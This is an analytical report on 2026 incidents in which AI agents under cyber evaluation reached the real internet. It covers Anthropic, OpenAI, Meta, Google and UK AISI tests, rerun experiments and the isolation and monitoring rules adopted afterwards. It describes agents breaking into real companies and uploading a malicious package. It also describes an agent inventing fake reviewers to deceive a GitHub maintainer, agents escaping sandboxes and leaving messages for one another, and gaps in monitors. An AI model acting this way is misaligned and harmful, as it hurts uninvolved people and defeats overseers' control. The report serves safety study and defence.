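All of that makes it hard to pick out an illegitimate attack, but it is a weaker excuse for missing the internet connection. If an environment is supposed to be sealed, any traffic to a public address is a sign of trouble, and a monitor can flag it regardless of its purpose. That only works if everyone agrees that the environment should be sealed.

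The low rate is not very reassuring. With thousands of runs for every release and several large customers, something that happens slightly less than once in 10,000 runs will still happen occasionally. Anthropic's figures come to about one run in 23,500. But many of those runs may have gone smoothly or had no internet connection, so the rate among models that were both stuck and online, which nobody has published, could be far higher.

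### The same problem at OpenAI, Meta and Google

On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models. As at Anthropic, a model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. OpenAI reports that the model also found and used login details for the site. When OpenAI disclosed the case on August 4, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was not finished.

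Meta confirmed its case the next day. In a Reuters story carried by Shepparton News, the company said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access and that the model then exploited a weakness in a third party's service. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, which also altered the victim's internal systems, according to The Information. An Irregular spokesperson called this the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).

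Meta's public statements were short. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on August 7 that the incident raised fundamental questions about Meta's sandboxing, whether it can detect such activity in real time, and how it authorizes tests with reduced safeguards.

In three incidents in May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies by guessing passwords or using exposed login details. It had been looking for information from a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. According to Google, the model stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to the Journal, as quoted by Willison, Google did not think the hacks warranted public disclosure because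 the model had done no harm and had stopped by itself.

That is a poor reason, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were working out in public what had gone wrong with a shared contractor, and three more cases from May would have helped. It would also have been useful to know that Gemini stopped, since Opus 4.7 had carried on in a very similar situation.

Irregular's tests account for nine disclosed incidents: four at Anthropic, one at OpenAI, one at Meta and three at Google. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the incident at AISI did not involve Irregular. There were probably fewer than nine victims, because Irregular writes that different models attacked the domain with the matching name. It also says that the site did not follow several common security practices. Models from more than one developer appear to have broken into the same poorly protected site, without its owner noticing, because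 of one badly chosen name.

Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. The fourth came from another task in the same environment. Irregular's description fits the incidents with the matching name but not the PyPI package or the research model's search for a new target, and its post discusses neither in detail. The open connection seems to have affected more of Irregular's tests than that description implies.

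METR (2026) reported on August 31 that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update. In the same post, METR reported that outsiders had used a stolen METR access key for three weeks and spent credits worth about $600,000. METR missed this partly because its evaluations already produce so much traffic and so many odd errors. Irregular's trouble with its logs is evidently not unusual, and it would be sensible to wait for METR's fuller update before relying on the first scan.

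### The dispute over cause

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. On this view, the models attacked real companies because Anthropic had told them they could not reach any real systems. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped.

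Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents in September. It writes that it had rushed to publish and should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

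Irregular does not think the incident with the matching name reveals anything particularly notable about any model, because most frontier models would have found the site easy to exploit. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google does not consider its cases misalignment. Irregular's argument shows only that the models were able to break in, which is hardly disputed, and has no bearing on whether they should have. Google has the better case because its model did stop, although only after it had got in.

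### Reruns with edited clues

Anthropic tested its July explanation by cutting the transcripts off at chosen points, changing the evidence the model saw, and letting it continue. If a model had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, clearer signs that the target was real should have stopped it.

Anthropic reran the test with signs of a real network added at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package. The signs raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet made a clear difference. After that statement, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it.

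Mythos 5 also seems to have been able to read the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled about 1% that way and had explained the rest away or ignored the question. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, it was most willing to admit this shortly after settling on its plan and much less willing later.

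Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. In July, Anthropic had suggested that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That may still be true, because a model that knows the limits from the beginning may never go outside them. But the incident ran to 1,881 actions, which is too long to rely on an instruction that loses more than half its effect in three turns.

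By contrast, Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, and it acted against the company in about two-thirds of reruns with or without extra evidence of this. The rate fell to about 23% when Anthropic added a notice to the company's system that access was not permitted, and to zero when it added a firmer note from the operator. The model had assumed that a company with the right name that it could reach from the exercise must have agreed to take part. When Anthropic asked who had authorized the attack, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

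The research model's decision to stop turned out to be partly luck. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it recognized a real company, allowing up to ten more actions, and it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. It might have stopped eventually if each action was an independent chance to reconsider, but Anthropic does not know whether that was the case. The July post had treated this model's behavior as grounds for cautious optimism, but the behavior no longer looks like strong evidence for that view.

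After Anthropic added a command for ending a broken task without a penalty, the same model used it in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times with a command that didn't work. Those two incidents might not have happened if the models had had a working way to quit.

Anthropic describes several limits of these experiments. The reruns start in the middle of a transcript, so a model may continue misbehavior already there. In the longer reruns, another Claude model made up the replies from the outside world. AI models also did most of the grading, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal activity, which gave what it calls weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down.

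Even so, the September explanation is the better one for Mythos 5, because a model that had only been fooled would have reacted more to the added clues. It is less clearly the better one for the other three. They showed poor judgment, but a stated scope, a working exit or a closed connection would probably have prevented most of the damage. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended.

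### The replication

Anthropic also built new tests that put other models in similar situations from the start. One was a misconfigured capture-the-flag task on a simulated internet, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope. An AI auditor ran the scenario and simulated the outside world. Anthropic counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. A separate test gave the models ordinary programming tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

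The table gives the results from Anthropic, roughly in order of the models' age.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Attempt to leave the sandbox in programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

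Anthropic emphasizes that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, its newer models, did much better than Mythos 5. That is true, but in the capture-the-flag test they did slightly worse than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. So either Mythos 5 was an unusually bad model and the others are all much alike, or the test does not measure quite what went wrong in the real incidents. The programming tasks show a clearer improvement over time. (Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model there too, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 was worse.)

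The absolute rates need more caution than the comparison with Mythos 5. The auditor tried to provoke bad behavior, so a fixed test would probably produce lower rates. Anthropic also doesn't know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur together in normal use. The biggest difficulty is that whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had written that the situation was fake in some way. This was true in the test, which was a simulation, but the same belief was false in the real incidents. It is therefore hard to tell from a test whether a model reasoned badly or correctly recognized that it was being tested.

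Anthropic also tested its models on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. This fits with OpenAI's finding that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around a blocked task.

Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it now says it was a mistake to leave one kind of task out of the model's training. These tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic also had weak evidence that the impossible tasks made models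 lazy. It released that version. In a later comparison on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

### METR's investigation

By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

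These terms are broader than OpenAI's, which fixed the dates and the questions in advance. Access to earlier transcripts matters because the January incident came to light only when Anthropic was preparing material for METR. In its description, Anthropic does not say whether it can remove material from METR's report, which was one of the main complaints about the OpenAI inquiry. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, about a month after an eight-week term starting in September would have ended.

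Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

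## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with internet access allowed

AISI deliberately gave its test machines internet access, whereas in Irregular's tests the access was a mistake, at least from its customers' point of view. Between July 25 and July 28, 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations used their internet access against real people and organizations, and one tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

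AISI found that no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack the institute's other systems. This is good news, but it is weak evidence that the sandbox was strong, because no agent tested it. The sandbox also didn't protect the people the agents targeted, because the agents could reach all of them through the internet connection that AISI had deliberately allowed.

### The evaluation

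AISI said it allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. The developers' classifiers were off, as is usual in such tests.

The evaluation compared a new cyber range with an existing one. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of scope, but it did not specify what they were allowed to do on the internet. In the bakery exercise, this would be like giving the model the practice machine's address, telling it to leave the tester's own server alone, and mentioning that it can go online if needed.

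AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of those runs. The table breaks them down using AISI's counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about a fifth of its runs, but the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. The agents at AISI found each other on GitHub, a public platform where programmers share code, while those at OpenAI had used an internal package store. Putting each agent in its own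 virtual machine does not prevent agents from finding each other if they can all post to the same website.

### The attempt on a public project

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for terms related to the exercise and found a software project on GitHub. The project was unrelated to the test, but the agent appears to have mistakenly connected the two. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the change. It also sent messages and files directly to people and planted instructions intended for AI coding assistants.

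When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, shows that the agent used another of its accounts to vouch for the code and planned the timing to make this look like an independent opinion. It also edited its earlier posts to seem harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considers this the clearest example it has seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so. *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), from the AI incident site Bot Mutiny, quotes Anthropic's October assessment, which called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

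The mistaken target resembles the company that was targeted because of its name in Irregular's test, but a better check of names would not have prevented AISI's mistake. AISI's agent searched for a match, and almost any set of keywords will match something on a site as large as GitHub.

AISI found no evidence that anybody was harmed. In one case, a member of the public ran the malicious code on their own system, and the agent briefly had access to it. The code did no damage because the person had been suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

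The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were less serious and came from a single run. In one, the model used a GitHub login token that another lab's agent had left in public, tried to get around account and request limits, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server inside its own test environment reachable from the internet and loaded it with attack code meant for software in the range. The attempt failed, and there is no sign that anyone connected to the server. The second action shows how loosely the prompt defined what was allowed, because the target was permitted and only the method was not. AISI counted it as unsanctioned because it involved real outside services that the task did not require.

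### Three days to notice, an hour to stop

The out-of-scope activity began on July 25. AISI noticed it on the morning of July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident, stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, isolated the machines and cut internal access to its most capable models.

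AISI's staff contained the incident well. When they saw what was happening, they stopped all the runs, including those without problems. OpenAI's responders had let the run continue after a comparable alert on June 27.

Detection was much weaker. The diagram of the GitHub case covers more than 34 hours, and a stranger seems to have recognized the malware before AISI knew it existed. The alert was also somewhat lucky, because an odd route out of the network triggered it, not an attack on a person. The test allowed connections to GitHub, so the agent might have raised no alarm if it had created its fake reviewers over an ordinary connection. AISI had no real-time monitor built for the evaluation, and it says one could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

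AISI told OpenAI about the incident on August 3, six days after the alert, and published its report the next day. Before publishing, it worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

### The causes AISI gives

AISI names persistence as one cause. Given a difficult objective, the agent kept trying routes until it reached some that involved deceiving people, though nobody had told it to. This explanation is accurate, but it would fit nearly every case in 2026, and testers also hope to see persistence when they are trying to measure a model's full capabilities. The other causes are more useful to know because AISI could have changed them.

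In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, and the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. This is consistent with ExploitGym, where agents given broken tasks accounted for most of the out-of-scope activity. AISI also thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive approaches. But in other runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly, so correcting the prompts would have reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

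AISI also did not tell the agents to keep their internet use within limits or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access). It explains that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend. This is partly reasonable, since the prompt had already said which networks were targets, and a human tester hired for the same job would not need a further rule against tricking a volunteer on GitHub. Still, writing such a rule takes almost no effort, and a tester who has removed some of a model's safeguards has more reason than usual to include one.

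The hardest cause to excuse is that AISI was still relying on a risk judgement it had made for weaker models. Few organizations were better placed to notice that models had improved, since AISI had been measuring the improvement on its own cyber ranges.

Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing. With the classifiers also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". He is right about attacks in general, but the invented reviewers were surprising, and AISI says it did not anticipate behavior of that kind or severity.

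Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new models. That seems unlikely here, because the report came from a government institute and much of it concerns the institute's own mistakes.

### The setup and AISI's own guidelines

AISI had published advice on this kind of decision a year earlier. Its sandboxing protocol, released alongside the Inspect toolkit, covers tooling, host isolation and network isolation separately. AISI wrote that more capable models and higher-stakes evaluations need more secure sandboxes. A senior person responsible for the risk was to settle the details case by case with the technical leads.

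The July setup was uneven across those axes. On the host axis, AISI used virtual machines, which it recommends for high-risk evaluations. On the tooling axis, the agents could run code and download more tools as they worked. On the network axis, AISI set hardly any limits. It had treated the evaluation as much more dangerous to its own systems than to anyone else's.

The protocol's origins may explain this. In 2025, AISI's main worry was that an agent would damage infrastructure by accident, and it described defences against models that deliberately attack their sandboxes as a subject of ongoing research. Strongly isolating the host is a sensible defence against accidents on the tester's own machines, but it doesn't stop an agent that leaves those machines alone and messages a stranger.

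Whether AISI broke its own guidelines is debatable. The guidelines left the network setting to the judgement of the people in charge, who had made that judgement for weaker models. Under the principle that security should rise with capability, they should have made a new one. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, where the agent's task is to attack systems. AISI now writes that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries, which is a fair criticism of what it did in July.

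METR's testing platform, Hawk, does not let an individual task grant itself internet access. If the wider set of evaluations does not allow access, Hawk rejects the task at the start. Someone therefore has to decide to allow access, whereas at AISI open access had become the default. That person can still make a bad decision, and Hawk's protection is also limited. When a user grants full internet access, Hawk blocks the agent from METR's other internal machines but leaves the rest of the internet open to it, much as it was at AISI.

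### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. The agent had called the people it was attacking "personas", which suggests that it took them for characters in the exercise. AISI's alignment researchers then tested whether the model had reached that view honestly, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

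A model can hold only so much text at once, so during long runs the control program periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and added facts to it, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a separate program with no internet access made up the replies. They also asked the model directly about the same situation.

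With about four added facts, Mythos 5's output stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 added facts, the model still attacked in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This matches Anthropic's reruns of its own Mythos 5 incident. In those reruns, reminding the model of the scope usually stopped it, but adding clues did not. An explicit prohibition is far more effective than clues, so leaving one out of AISI's instructions was a real omission. Even so, a failure rate of around one in ten is much too high for a safeguard used alone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) cautions testers against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

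Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's behavior "motivated reasoning", which is much like the biased reasoning that Anthropic had described in September. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, all of which supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models used these arguments less than Mythos 5 did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

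The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model could more easily argue for that conclusion without using bad arguments. The comparison between models is more convincing. So is the finding that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without any new evidence for it.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. The researchers tested seven models with the edited summaries, and only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The other six often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in only three of them, all from Anthropic.

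The researchers then built 100 simulated security challenges to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so in 1% of runs or fewer, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because when GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles. A more capable but otherwise similar model might have continued.

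The low rates for Anthropic's newest models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer models did so much more often. The newer models may have behaved well because they recognized the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently credit the training, which seems right given these data.

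AISI also admits that most of its evidence comes from what the models wrote, which nobody can fully verify, and that it lacked the details of the models' training. It is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. As far as is known, METR had not published its findings by early December.

### The argument over realism

A test without internet access can underestimate a model. If the model fails because it cannot look something up, but a criminal could give the same model internet access, the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak. Irregular defends controlled access for this reason, though it concedes that such access may let models get past the limits of the test. AISI notes that many of its evaluations need outside services that it does not control, because agents have to browse documentation or work with code repositories.

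However, AISI's two reasons for allowing access in July justify quite different amounts of it. To download tools, an agent mostly needs to read from a modest number of sites. To have everything that a real attacker has, it also needs to be able to write to strangers and open accounts. AISI gave the agents this broader access but expected them to use it only for tasks such as downloading tools, since they weren't permitted to act outside the range.

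A list of permitted sites would only partly fix this, because GitHub hosts a lot of security software and is also where the agent found its victims. A control that lets an agent download from such a site would have to stop it from posting there.

Internet access can also distort the measurement it is meant to improve. Every run in a sealed range starts from the same conditions, but an agent with internet access may use accounts left by an earlier agent. If it then succeeds, nobody can be sure how much it achieved on its own.

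A simulated internet is a compromise, and AISI used one for its follow-up experiments, but capable models can tell that it is fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. This is a serious problem for testing whether a model behaves well. It may matter less for testing how well a model can hack, because a model that thinks its target is fake can still use its full ability. But a poor simulation could also mislead the model about what would work.

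A sealed test may give too low a score, but the tester can reduce that risk by supplying more tools and documentation in advance, and can report the result as a minimum. An open test that goes wrong harms somebody who never agreed to take part. For ordinary capability testing, that seems a strong reason to start from a closed network and add only what a particular task needs.

Nobody involved now defends the July arrangement as it was. AISI still wants realistic tests, but it expects testers to justify internet access each time. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI was ready to resume most of its evaluation work by October 1, with tighter network controls and real-time monitoring in place. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds that test environments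 must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

Irregular wants the field to agree on standards for internet access and plans to address them in a white paper. OpenAI has said it will review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access. Anthropic has gone further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which it had meant to run offline.

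## Isolation and monitoring rules adopted after the incidents

Other settings besides internet access also changed after the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Irregular have all published new rules for cyber evaluations. The rules overlap a good deal, but they differ in detail and in how much each organization had finished when it published.

Anthropic published the most complete set of rules on August 31. It asks outside testers to commit to them and says it also follows them internally. OpenAI included a plan for its research systems in its August technical report and described the new environment in October. On August 4, AISI promised to tighten control of internet access, add real-time monitoring, and review how it designs tests. It had made these changes by October 1, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on cybersecurity. Irregular has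 the shortest list and leaves the hardest question, internet access, to a later white paper.

Anthropic admits that before July it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but in that effort it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The new rules aim to provide several independent controls (defence in depth), so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system.

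### Closing the network

Under Anthropic's rules, a sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the interface through which programs send requests to the model. OpenAI bars high-risk work from connecting to the internet, either directly or through another machine. At most, such work can use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Both rules limit what an agent can reach so that it can't attack outsiders' systems, whatever it believes about its surroundings.

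Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need the internet. Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. The condition is sensible, but it makes internet access depend on how well the monitoring works, which is the least settled part of the rules.

Anthropic also wants the sandbox to contain no access keys, which work like passwords that let programs use the model. The rules give no reason, but an agent that held a key could leak it or start more copies of the model with nobody watching. The theft of METR's key shows that outsiders want such keys, but no published account attributes a model's break-in to one.

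OpenAI has since removed the shared login that all its agents used for the package store. The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that a tester can quickly revoke. These measures would have made a stolen or shared login less useful, although the agents would still have had access to the store, which they needed for their work.

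### Stronger sandboxes and a second barrier

On July 20, OpenAI began to require small virtual machines for everything that ran in its container service. OpenAI's August plan makes virtual machines a standing requirement for high-risk or untrusted model code. The agents had shown why on July 19, when they used a publicly known flaw in the shared kernel to leave a container and take over the machine underneath. (That container belonged to the package store, so a rule that covered only the agents' sandboxes would not have helped.)

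Anthropic has moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and uses unreleased models to look for ways to escape them. AISI was already using virtual machines in July.

Virtual machines are a better barrier than containers, but they are not perfect and are probably not enough on their own. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that when the company had its strongest models attack the rebuilt environment, they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from each other. The agents in July had done much the same things. OpenAI found these problems in a test designed to look for them, which is far better than how it found the earlier ones, and it has resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

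For this reason, OpenAI now limits network traffic both at the sandbox and, independently, at the cluster the sandbox runs on. If someone running the bakery exercise forgot to close the sandbox's connection, the cluster's firewall would still block the traffic. OpenAI is also adding controls to prevent an agent, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

The two layers also must not share exceptions. OpenAI's outbound controls failed in July only because they made an exception for the package store, and a second firewall with the same exception would have let the agents through too.

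The most important fix was probably OpenAI's removal of the Artifactory store from the environment in July. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk sandboxes can reach, and by October it had built offline environments for its models. Removing shared services closes a route to the internet and takes away a place where agents can leave each other messages. At AISI, the agents communicated through GitHub, which testers cannot remove, so limiting network access is the only comparable remedy there.

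### Checking the settings and the sandbox

Anthropic requires testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, because machines meant to be isolated may still have network access. A single check would not be enough because, as OpenAI points out, gaps can appear through human error or when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks.

Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere.

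EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports what Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November. He said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company fixed this the same day. His account fits a configuration mistake better than a misunderstanding between Irregular and its customers, although there may have been both. Irregular now plans to agree on the set-up in writing, which would address a misunderstanding, but only checking the actual machines would catch a configuration mistake. If the repair took less than a day, that check would have taken little time.

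Anthropic also requires the tester to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses before the evaluation, and then try to escape. The tester tells the model to stop and report if it succeeds, and people supervise closely. The sandbox has no internet access during this exercise and ideally sits inside a second sandbox, in case the model does not stop.

It is better to have a model practise escaping before the evaluation, so that any hole is found first, because the model will have the same abilities during the evaluation, when it may run thousands of times with less supervision. Anthropic recommends long testing because a model that fails to get out in an afternoon may still manage it in one run out of a thousand.

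This rehearsal can't replace checking the settings, because a tester who disconnects the internet for it may never learn that the connection is open in the real run. Irregular's customers had that problem, and a very strong sandbox would have passed the rehearsal without protecting them.

Irregular has set up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. OpenAI is building tools that use its models to test the research environment regularly, and wants to make this testing continuous.

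### Checking the task and the prompt

Anthropic tells testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because an agent that cannot finish a task will often look for another way. AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. AISI's wording is better because a task whose only solution lies outside the scope is still solvable in principle, and is particularly bad to give a persistent model.

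OpenAI's plan of action has no such rule, which is surprising given how many of the agents on its message board were stuck on tasks that no model had solved. OpenAI says the scale of its training runs makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. It could drop every ExploitGym task that no model has solved, but some of those are probably just hard, and developers need hard tasks to find the limits of a new model.

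Checking training environments takes a lot of work. Last April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt and reviewed them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks, bad configurations and rewards a model could earn by cheating. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which let flawed environments stay in training longer.

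A check before the run also misses tasks that break later, as two did in the incidents on Irregular's machines. A model whose task has broken needs a working way to quit, and Anthropic's September reruns suggest that it would use one. The August rules for outside testers do not require one.

As a last preparation, Anthropic wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and to phrase those limits as instructions. A prompt can say "You should not access the internet" but not "You do not have internet access."

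If a tester leaves a connection open by mistake, the claim that there is no connection is false and misleads the model. The instruction not to use one still applies if the model finds it. The list of permitted actions covers cases like AISI's, where the prompt did not say what the agents could do on the internet.

All this takes a few lines of text, so there is no good reason to leave it out. But OpenAI's agents often noted that Hugging Face was not an authorized target and attacked it anyway, so a tester should not expect too much from the text.

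### Stopping a run

The other half of the rules is for catching runs that have already gone wrong. Anthropic asks testers to run a monitor continuously over the model's thinking, actions and network traffic. The monitor can be another model or a fixed set of rules, and the tester must give it the scope of the exercise. When a run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a human and ends the exercise.

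For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape its environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

OpenAI relies more on people. Its monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page on-duty staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

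Under this 30-minute rule, the responders who let the ExploitGym run continue on June 27 would have had to show that nothing was wrong. They could not have done so, because the agents were moving through the research network. On July 19, the first attempts to stop the runs came five and a half hours after the alert.

Whether half an hour is fast enough depends on the harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took almost 13 hours to get from one server to several clusters, so even an hour's delay would have left time to limit the damage. But Mythos 5's malicious package was on PyPI for less than an hour, and 15 systems installed it. If a single action can't be undone, only blocking it in advance helps.

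OpenAI's products have an optional "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks certain actions before they run. In early experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. For research, however, OpenAI's plan emphasizes alerts and quick shutdown. In August, the company was still developing tools to halt every run of a given model or task at once, and to end evaluations automatically if staff did not answer a page.

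AISI has introduced monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Irregular is expanding its manual review and working on its monitoring, though it acknowledges that there is too much material for people to read unaided.

The authority to stop a run matters as much as the alert. OpenAI is now specifying who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. The Australian guidance adds that testers should try out their emergency shutdown procedures. Doing so can reveal faults before an incident.

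Monitoring a model during training will teach it to evade the monitor if the training rewards it for getting past. Anthropic says it modified the training version of its classifier to avoid creating that incentive, but doesn't explain how.

### How good the monitors are

Almost all the evidence on these monitors comes from the companies that built them, and they mostly tested the monitors on incidents they already knew about.

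OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, which began early on July 11. That estimate is not very precise. The agents had been on the internet since just after midnight on July 8, so the alert could have come almost two days after they got out, and perhaps after they had taken over the application on Modal. It would still have been a great improvement on what happened.

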